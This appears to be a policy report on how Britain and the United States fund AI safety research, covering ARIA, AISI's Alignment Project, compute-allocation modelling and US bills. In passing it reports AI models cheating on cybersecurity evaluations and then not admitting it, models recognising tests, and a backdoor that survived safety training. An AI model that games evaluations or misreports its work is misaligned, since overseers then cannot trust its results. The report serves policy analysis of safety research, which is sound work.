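The three areas of the Singapore Consensus would be poor alternatives to one another, because every system needs all three. Risk assessment, for example, cannot replace safe development. A law with one track for each area would fund useful work, but the tracks would do different jobs, as the three French tracks do. If development failed, the other two tracks would mainly help people notice and limit the damage.

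Shah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI risk. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The other two are honest mistakes by the AI and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems with no single one at fault. Their plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment. These are separate problems, so solving one would not make up for failing to solve the other.

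A legislature could fund two approaches to misalignment with some confidence that they would fail for different reasons. In the first, developers try to train a model to have the right goals, using better oversight and robust training. In the second, they monitor the model and restrict its access, so that it can do less harm if the training fails. However, monitoring would become less effective as models do less of their reasoning in writing.

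Dung and Mai's categories are the closest to a list of rivals, since each contains ways of doing roughly the same job, but choosing methods from different categories does not guarantee independence. Weak-to-strong generalization counts as scalable oversight and RLAIF as learning from feedback, yet both have the same seven entries in the table. A law might do better to require tracks with different failure modes. For example, it could reserve one track for methods that still work when nobody can reliably judge a model's answers. Such a requirement would also be easier to keep up to date than a list of techniques, though somebody would have to decide whether each proposal qualified.

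### No agreed test of success

Warp Speed's officials could compare vaccines by counting how many people fell ill. AI safety research has no comparable endpoint, because the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened. Researchers have to infer the risk from how a model behaves in tests, and a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently.

A review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it is to agree that a system is safe. The company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. Its *Risk Report* (2026) supports this with eight main claims, several of them qualified with phrases such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely". The company acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognize tests more often than it believes, or might change suddenly as they grow.

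Researchers at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

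If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its good record does not show that any safety technique works, which makes it very hard to compare research tracks. The next model may also not be safe. A legislature that accepted such a record as success could continue every track or close the wrong one.

Thresholds set in advance help less than they might seem to. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low for the company's July models, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's August report had also updated that threshold. A company can revise its own policy, but a developer with an interest in the result should not be able to change the endpoint for public funding.

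AI systems can also make a failed experiment look successful. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each and found that all five sometimes cheated to finish a task. When asked, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI said such cheating is especially dangerous in AI safety research, where success is hard to verify. As models do more of that research, a track's best result could come from cheating that its team missed.

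One narrower endpoint is whether a method finds or removes a flaw that researchers have planted in a model. In one experiment that Dung and Mai describe, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and standard safety training did not remove it. A law could close tracks that repeatedly fail such tests. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, since a flaw that arises naturally in training may not resemble a planted one.

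Nobody can observe a nuclear waste repository for 100,000 years either, but geologists can measure how water moves through clay, and studying the rock does not change how it behaves.

### Systems that change during the research

The clay at Bure did not change during the French programme, but AI systems change much faster than most public research programmes can. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then significantly exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

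A doubling every 4.7 months would mean a roughly 200-fold increase over a three-year research track, and even the slower estimate would mean more than a 20-fold increase. AISI does not know whether the faster rate will continue, and these tests cover only one kind of work. Still, a method researchers choose for today's models could be obsolete before they finish testing it, and AI progress has already overtaken one British programme.

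The tests also become obsolete. The two newer models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which made it hard to measure how much better they were. A law that named one benchmark as its endpoint would soon have the same problem. The law could instead let an independent evaluator replace the tests, as long as it announces the new ones before the results come in.

More frequent reviews would also help, but a short programme favours techniques that already work on current systems. Scientist AI would need a different kind of training from the start, so a two-year deadline could eliminate it before anyone had tested it properly. A government may need to review fast-moving work every few months and give more basic research several years, though this makes the tracks harder to compare.

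### Committing computing power in advance

Safety researchers compete for chips with the people who make models more capable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model dated November, examines how a regulator should divide one company's computing power among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

Capability advances at the rate φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where F is the capability reached so far, x is the share of computing power used for capability research, K is the company's total computing power, and φ(F) reflects how much the company's own models speed up research. With ε at 0.5, halving x slows progress to about 71% of its previous rate. The company starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI goes from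 automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months.

The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control. The risk grows with each month that a capable system exists and with each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk, so earlier research protects for longer. The regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe without delaying any capability by more than a year or cutting service to customers too much.

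Gan took the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present its probabilities as estimates. In the scenario, taking a limited amount of computing power from customers and spending most of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance starts lower. The chance is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period, so H falls by about half in both cases.

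The computing power could also come from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers have to wait longer for better models and for any chips that become free when the research ends. Taking computing power from customers does less harm if it leaves them with more than 63.5% of the company's total. Below that, some should come from capability research too.

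Gan also examines how much worse a regulator does by fixing constant shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan measures this as regret, the difference between the result of the chosen rule and the best result possible with full knowledge. For example, if a rule leaves a 52% risk and the best rule would have left 50%, its regret is 2 percentage points. The regulator chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Among the safety technologies tested, committing early leads to little regret unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

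That exception, called a capability spillover, may be common. RLHF makes models follow instructions better, which is one reason companies adopted it. Spillovers change how much capability and service a rule takes away, so a regulator who learns about them may find that a different division would keep those losses acceptable. This was much less of a concern in the earlier programmes, because research on neutralizing nerve agent did not make the remaining weapons more dangerous.

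Spillovers also make a reserved share hard to enforce. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research. The Singapore Consensus excludes work that only makes AI more powerful, but this does not settle how to count a technique that makes AI both safer and more powerful. A company could meet a 10% requirement largely with work it would have done anyway.

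Gan's model supports setting a total share for safety early. It can't be used to decide how to divide that share among tracks, because it treats all safety knowledge as a single stock. It also covers only one company, represents that company's rivals as a deadline, and assumes the danger ends once AI reaches the final level of capability. The last assumption matters most, because it makes early safety work look better than it would if new dangers kept appearing.

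### Evidence and equipment in private hands

The US government owned the chemical weapons it wanted to destroy, and the French state controlled the main organizations in its nuclear waste research. In AI, private companies hold the leading models, most of the computing power and much of the evidence about risk. AISI's leaders warned in their letter that companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. A publicly funded team could therefore spend a year developing a method for models that the companies have already replaced.

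Outside researchers can see more when a company cooperates. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. They concluded that development was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not properly check them.

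Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This concern is reasonable, since publishing everything would not always make AI safer, but the argument would also suit a company that did not want outsiders to examine its work.

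The chemical weapons programme dealt with a similar conflict by letting four members of its citizens' group read companies' proprietary data under confidentiality agreements. A law could give an independent evaluator the same kind of access to AI companies' data and let it report its conclusions to legislators in private. Mother Jones points out that the companies currently decide how much access evaluators receive. To let a public research team try its method on a leading model, the law would also have to pay for computing power and require a company to provide the model.

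## British public funding of AI safety research

Britain funds research on several approaches to AI safety, but no statute specifies which ones the government must support. Officials choose, as American officials did with Covid-19 vaccines. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees. The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to 60 research projects. Parliament did not need to vote when ARIA cancelled an £18 million part of its programme in late 2025, before awarding the money, or when AISI backed away from a promised second round of grants in 2026.

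### What the 2022 Act leaves open

The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* created ARIA as a corporation legally separate from the Crown. The government broadly modelled it on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the military. ARIA can support work in any science or technology through grants, loans, investments or prizes. The Act does not specify a research field or a minimum number of programmes or approaches.

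Section 3 allows ARIA to "give particular weight" to research that could bring large benefits but "carries a high risk of failure". It does not require ARIA to do so, and ARIA could legally fund only projects that are likely to succeed, but the government expected it to be more ambitious. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) predict that ARIA will achieve only a small fraction of its goals. They also predict that the failures will have some value, for example if scientists find another promising technology along the way.

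Section 3 allows ARIA to fund research that may fail, but nothing in the Act requires it to fund a second idea in case the first fails. ARIA could therefore put all its AI safety money into one high-risk idea and still comply fully with section 3.

The Act protects ARIA quite well from ministers' orders. Ministers can direct its work only when national security requires it. They appoint the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can remove these appointees on any grounds they consider appropriate. Non-executive members must outnumber the executives. The chair appoints the executives, apart from the first chief executive, and ministers can block or remove an executive only for national security reasons. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until 2032, ten years after the Act passed, and would then need the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

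Parliament protected ARIA itself for ten years, but did not guarantee its funding or protect any particular research programme. Under the Act, a minister "may" give ARIA grants and attach conditions to them, but does not have to give any particular sum. The government's original commitment of £800 million came from its spending plans, not from the Act. A minister who disliked a research programme could not order ARIA to end it, but could reduce ARIA's next grant.

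The Act does not mention programme directors, the people who design ARIA's programmes and choose the projects. It lets ARIA delegate any of its functions to its staff. According to the Explanatory Notes, the directors were expected to have "significant autonomy", but ARIA gives them that autonomy by choice and could withdraw it.

### The design of Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had worked on the idea for years. He wanted to keep a powerful AI system inside a secure facility and use it to design narrower systems, such as a controller for an electricity grid. Each design would come with a proof that it met a written safety specification, at least within a mathematical model of the grid. The specification might cap the probability of a blackout relative to the existing grid.

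The method relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. To show that a controller keeps a grid stable, an AI might look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. If that quantity always falls after a disturbance, the grid will settle down again. Finding one for a complicated controller can be extremely hard, but a much simpler program can check the AI's proposal. People would then have to trust the checker, the model of the grid and the specification, but not the AI.

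ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas and later changed all of them.

| Original area | Purpose | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs | Expanded and renamed Tooling |
| Machine learning | Training AI systems to use those tools, in a new non-profit organization | Cancelled, with its £18 million moved to Tooling |
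| Applications | Trying the method on problems such as energy and supply chains | Kept, but with new work focused on cybersecurity |

The machine-learning team needed the tools, and the applications needed both, so these areas were not rival tracks. In a national portfolio, the whole programme would count as one track, the one for formal guarantees.

For the machine-learning area, ARIA planned a single £18 million award, about 30% of the programme's budget, to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. It wanted the award to found an institution as much as to buy research. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA let companies and universities apply only by creating a separate British non-profit, because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security themselves. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders. Proposals could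 include up to ten pages on the technical questions and up to forty on the organization, including how its board would stay loyal to the public interest.

ARIA also asked applicants to predict how much their work would improve on existing tools over two years, allowing for the progress AI would make anyway. The competition ended because of AI progress before ARIA could compare the answers.

### Why ARIA cancelled the award

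Applications were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before they closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. He expected companies' general models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon, without a dedicated laboratory. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed on a call. Dalrymple gave this account in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November as *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). His evidence was that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same pattern.

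The forecast of faster progress seems to have been right. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as programme director in 2026, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. The testers estimated that the work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A small laboratory that spent 2026 teaching AI systems to write proofs might well have produced systems that were worse at it than the companies' next models.

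General progress may not have replaced everything ARIA wanted from the award. The non-profit would have given Britain a group with strong security, an independent board and its own AI systems. Without it, the programme depends on models that private companies control. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they do not, the checker should still reject a false proof, but a model could mislead the people who write the specification. The companies' methods for aligning their models would then have failed, and ARIA's approach would have become weaker at the same time.

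Before the cancellation, the non-profit was due to approve the requirements for some of the tools in May 2026 and take over their maintenance in the second half of 2027. The programme ends in December 2027, and Ammann says ARIA is still working out how to maintain the tools afterwards.

ARIA then reconsidered the rest of the programme, dropping a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and moving the emphasis to cybersecurity, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Projects from the first round could continue to their scheduled end. Dalrymple's original plan had offered narrow, guaranteed systems as an alternative to releasing dangerous general ones. ARIA decided that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release such general systems openly.

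In her plan, published in May, Ammann gives another reason for the change. The programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a mathematical "gatekeeper", and she thinks timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. ARIA's latest funding call, which closed in July, invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them.

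Verified software is useful whoever writes it, and would help defend against attacks by both people and AI systems. But it does not solve the programme's original problem of how to use a powerful AI without trusting it to act freely. *Funded projects* shows that by September ARIA had moved the programme from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The programme kept its name and its £59 million. A legislature that only counted open programmes would not have noticed that one of its approaches to AI safety had largely become an approach to cybersecurity.

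### If Parliament had named the track

If the 2022 Act had required ARIA to fund machine learning for guaranteed-safe AI until the end of 2027, three officials could not have ended that track with a conversation and a call. ARIA would have needed Parliament to amend the Act, and ordinary legislation is slow. The Act itself became law almost a year after the government published its detailed policy. ARIA could have rejected every applicant in the meantime, but the £18 million would have sat unused or gone into another competition that its director did not believe in.

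The length of the delay would have depended on the law's wording. A rule that set only a minimum number of tracks, like the US order on chemical weapons, would have let ARIA drop this track as long as it still had enough others. A law could also let an agency close a named track once it had published its reasons and heard from an independent evaluator. That might take a few weeks, a short delay compared with a two-year award.

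This track was unusually easy to close because ARIA had not yet signed the main contract. It had paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals, but nobody had hired staff or bought equipment with the £18 million. Closing a laboratory with fifty employees halfway through its work would have been harder, with or without a statute. A law could get much of the same advantage by requiring a fresh decision just before each large award.

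A slower decision would also have given someone outside the agency time to question it. An evaluator might have accepted Dalrymple's forecast and still asked whether Britain needed the non-profit for its security and independence. ARIA must report to ministers every year, and they must lay the report before Parliament, but that comes too late to affect a decision like this one. On the evidence so far, stopping the research quickly was probably right, but the case for giving up the non-profit was weaker.

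### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has less legal independence than ARIA. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can redirect it without changing the law. AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million, a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

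Researchers had six weeks to apply. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board assessed them. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote in late 2025 that about 100 proposals were very promising but that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short.

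New backers provided another £12 million, and in February 2026 AISI announced 60 grants to teams in eight countries. They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. AISI had planned to decide in November, according to its *Application Guidance* (2025), and the search for more funding may explain part of the delay.

The project's two research goals are to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI arranged the research questions by academic discipline so that people from other fields could find the ones they might answer. The funded work covers mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other subjects.

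AISI singled out three of the projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information. They are studying, for example, whether designers can shape a system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers and forgets.
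- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Today's methods can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the training will reach.

This range is much wider than any of the earlier laws required, and it includes Scientist AI, one of the methods that Dung and Mai wanted public money to support. However, a maximum of £1 million will not pay for training a leading model, so the grants can test ideas but cannot develop them very far.

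Projects from different disciplines can also fail for the same reason. Game theorists may prove that a debate between two AI systems has a safe equilibrium, a state in which neither gains by changing its strategy. The proof is of little use if practical training never reaches that equilibrium, which is a question for learning theory. Several projects in economics and mathematics could all fail for this reason. To check for shared assumptions, AISI would have to sort its 60 projects by what each one assumes.

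### The second round

In February 2026, the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised that a second round would open in the summer. The project's website still said in March that this was expected. By August, the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, and no second round appears to have opened since.

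The most plausible explanation is that AISI lost several of the people who ran the first round. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was leaving for family reasons and would stay on as an adviser. In June, he and other members of AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit, to found Resolution, a research organization based mainly in Berkeley, California. Neither Irving nor Resolution connects the departures with the second round, so this explanation is a guess.

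*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October. That makes a general shortage of money look less likely, at least by then. The article describes AISI as a tester of powerful models and does not mention alignment grants, so the increase may not help the researchers who were waiting for a second round.

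The change matters more because the first round used all the money, leaving none for a second batch of the kind Scherer's calculations supported. AISI could have used a second batch to give more money to the best projects or to fund approaches that the first had missed. It would have had plenty of candidates, since it had turned down 41 of its 101 shortlisted proposals.

British researchers had only a statement of intent to hold a second funding round. No one had a legal duty to open it, or even to explain why it did not happen. By contrast, when the US Energy Department halted its search for a second nuclear waste site in 1986, critics could point to a law that required the search.

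### Whether to leave the choice to an agency

Members of Parliament could hardly have judged whether Silverstein and Ganguli's training method deserved a grant, but AISI could find specialists able to do so. It announced 60 awards less than seven months after opening the competition. If Parliament had tried to list the same projects in a law, many of the teams would have moved on to other work before it passed.

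People with this expertise can leave, though, as AISI's experience shows. Resolution plans its own portfolio of approaches and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, several times what the Alignment Project awarded. AI safety as a whole may benefit, but Britain has lost people who knew how to run its fund. Although a statute could not have kept them, it could have required the department to replace them and hold the next funding round.

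An agency can also stop work that no longer makes sense. Congress found this very difficult with the Clinch River reactor, but ARIA has no voters to please in the places where it spends money. Dalrymple's decision to close part of his own programme is encouraging because programme managers seldom volunteer to do so. It was not a severe test, however, because the £18 million stayed in Safeguarded AI and went to tools that he also wanted.

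ARIA and AISI are each free to choose their own work, and no law makes anyone responsible for checking what their combined portfolios miss. The portfolios are not entirely separate, because ARIA helps to fund AISI's Alignment Project. Two of the project's seven advisers, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, express support on AISI's website for approaches that seek provable guarantees, which is also the broad idea behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

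Supporters of delegation can reply that AISI funded 60 varied projects without a legal quota, whereas a law would probably have named three or four approaches. This is a good argument against a fixed list, but it does not show that the variety will last, because it depended on officials who wanted it, and several of them have left. Irving argues that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies. If he is right, the public programmes are one of the few places where the missing strategies can get support, so it matters a good deal whether these programmes continue.

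ARIA's critics worry more about how the agency spends public money. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* (2026), describe awards from across its programmes, including £10.9 million to an American venture capital firm to run fellowships for AI researchers. The firm had set up a British subsidiary the day before it received the award. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, said it was unclear how such awards met the Act's aim of benefiting Britain. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain and that its contracts bring the benefits of foreign work back to Britain. The Act does little to settle this, because it only requires ARIA to "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting Britain. A duty to maintain several approaches to AI safety would be just as hard to enforce if Parliament worded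 it that loosely.

The Alignment Project also takes money from the companies whose products it studies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services back the project too. Zico Kolter, one of the project's advisers, sits on OpenAI's board. A company could use its position to steer grants away from research that might embarrass it or lead to stricter regulation.

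OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence which projects were selected and only increased the number AISI could fund. AISI had written its research questions and reviewed the applications before OpenAI joined, which supports this account. OpenAI's contribution paid for about twelve projects at the average grant size. OpenAI also makes a sensible case for paying outsiders to do "uncorrelated work", in case companies' current methods stop working.

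Donors would find later rounds easier to influence, because officials who know they will need another £12 million from outside might avoid topics that likely donors dislike, even if nobody asks them to. There is no sign that this has happened. Parliament could remove the risk by paying for the whole fund, but in the first round it would have had to replace the outside money itself or accept a much smaller portfolio.

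## AI safety research in US law and bills

The United States appears to have no law that requires the government to fund several named approaches to AI safety at once. Existing law supports AI research broadly and leaves most choices to the agencies, though a short provision in one of the long defence or spending acts could be an exception. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would fund some safety research, often through prizes, but none clearly requires more than one approach.

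### What the law requires now

The main statute is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of the defence act for 2021. It authorized about $4.8 billion for AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF) over the five years ending in fiscal year 2025. It also provides for a network of AI research institutes, each of which must focus on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a challenge that cuts across sectors, such as trustworthiness. An institute that focuses on a sector must do some work on safety and security in that sector.

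These rules divide the research by subject rather than by method. NSF could comply by funding twenty institutes for different industries and none that study how to control a highly capable system. The Act also lets the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, support work on safe and robust AI, but does not specify which methods to try.

The White House came closer to naming tracks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for a research programme, led by the military research agency DARPA, on interpretability, robustness and control (limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it misbehaves). These would be three reasonably different tracks, but the plan provides no money, and the White House can drop it without a vote.

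The amount of money that followed is hard to trace. The plan gave a role in the programme to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that tests leading models. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the center has many other duties. Britain's Alignment Project awarded more than three times that amount in a single round.

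Congress passes a defence act almost every year, so members often attach other measures to it. Part of the 1996 order on chemical weapons was in one. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes provisions in the act for 2026 on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. These cover the government's own use of AI, not a national research portfolio. Congress had not finished the act for 2027 by December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add limits on chip exports to China to that act, but describes no similar push for safety research.

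### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which covers most of federal AI policy. Section 422 comes closest to funding several safety approaches. It would give the White House science office a year to set up prize competitions for "specific, well-defined, and measurable challenges".

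The office would draw up a list of priorities, which "may include" fourteen that the draft suggests. These include interpretability and a better understanding of AI in areas such as control, robustness against foreign adversaries, and steerability (how reliably people can direct a system). They also include ship navigation, detecting fentanyl at the border, and modernizing old government software. Because the suggestions are optional, the office could comply fully without offering any safety prizes.

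Even if "may" were changed to "shall", interpretability could stay on the list for years without a prize, because the draft requires details only for those priorities "for which there will be a prize competition".

For each competition, the office would have to publish the problem, the measures of success and the award. The section sets no prize amounts and appoints no outside evaluator. Agencies would report to Congress within 60 days of each award and every two years. The programme would end five years after the law passed. Setting it up could take the first year, so competitors might have only four, which is short for a method that needs a new kind of AI system.

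Section 422 would also let NSF and the Commerce and Transportation departments fund other research on the same priorities. Each initiative would have to benefit American industry and economic competitiveness. Safety methods that make products slower or less capable might not qualify, although Dung and Mai most want public money to support these methods.

Other parts of the draft would provide some of what researchers need. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes testbeds where government laboratories and companies could evaluate AI systems together, and a National AI Research Resource that would provide computing power and data. The national laboratories would charge for their help unless the Commerce Secretary waived the cost. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, mainly to write voluntary standards, evaluate models and license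 private auditors.

The draft also defines some of the terms that a multi-track mandate would need. It defines interpretability as how accurately people can understand the way a model processes information and reaches its outputs, including whether they can find the causes of deceptive behaviour. It also defines robustness against attack. A law could use both definitions to stop an agency from relabelling ordinary projects as safety research, but this draft guarantees no research money for either field.

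### The split into separate bills

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors divided it into eleven bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. As one bill, it might have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bills assigned to the House science committee cleared it that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Obernolte said then that the bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

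The separate CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, down from $300 million over three years in the original draft. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called its figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress.

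The same committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Obernolte warned that the rising cost of computing could otherwise leave advanced AI research to large companies working "behind closed doors". The resource could help several kinds of safety research at once, but the bill would support AI research generally, so safety researchers would have to compete with other researchers for computing time.

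### Other research bills

The AI Grand Challenges Act, introduced in February 2026, also relies on prizes. According to the American Institute of Physics tracker entry *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), it would authorize NSF's director "to identify grand challenges and award competitive prizes" for AI research and development. That purpose is not limited to safety, and the authorization does not oblige the director to award prizes.

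In April, Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a broader bill that combines more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) has sections on prizes, on NIST research into good development practices and on AI research at the Energy Department. It would also establish CAISI, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The center's activities "may include" research on how to measure safety and robustness, so an agency with little money or interest could leave this out.

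H.R. 6402, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), is more directly about safety. Kevin Kiley of California introduced it in December 2025. It would require the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the government, to set up a grant programme for "safe AI models and safe AI research". The Academy would first consult the public on guiding principles. Within a year it would send two congressional committees a detailed plan, including a budget, a list of areas that need more research and a way to judge whether grantees had achieved what they promised.

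The bill provides no money and names no approaches. It is sensible for legislators who do not know the field to ask experts for a plan before voting on funds, and the Academy could recommend a good portfolio. But the Academy could also recommend a single approach, and Congress would not have to fund its recommendations. The Academy would also run the programme and judge the results, so the programme would have no independent evaluator. The drafting looks hasty in places. For example, the bill gives these duties to the Academy's "Director", although a president leads the Academy.

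Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, proposes federal grants and a NIST programme. The research would look for ways to monitor AI systems for "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" and goals of their own, and to prevent these, according to his office's description, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. The description calls for starting to spend "a few million" on the danger but gives no exact sum or deadline and names no evaluator.

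Sherman names the problems to prevent rather than the methods to try, which leaves room for new ideas. However, some of the problems are much easier to test for than others. Researchers can check whether a system can copy itself to another computer, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness, and a system without it could still be dangerous. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all work on truly catastrophic risks, so Sherman's office overstates the gap when it claims that "virtually nothing" is being done about them.

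The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can do AI research without people, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an announcement from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Federal evaluators could request, but not require, internal figures from companies, such as how much work they complete without human review. The announcement mentions no research grants, but the figures would help anyone running a portfolio of safety research judge how soon a track's methods and tests might become obsolete.

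| Proposal | Support for research | Body in charge | Safety approaches required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, section 422 | Prizes | White House science office and other agencies | None |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Prizes | NSF | None in its stated purpose |
| H.R. 6402 | Grants | National Academy of Sciences | None |
| AI Research and Threat Assessment Act | Grants and a NIST programme | NIST for the programme | Monitoring and prevention, but no named methods |
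| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | No grants announced | CAISI | None |

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

### Whether the regulatory bills pay for research

The bills that have drawn the most attention would regulate AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison does not mention research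 funding in any of them.

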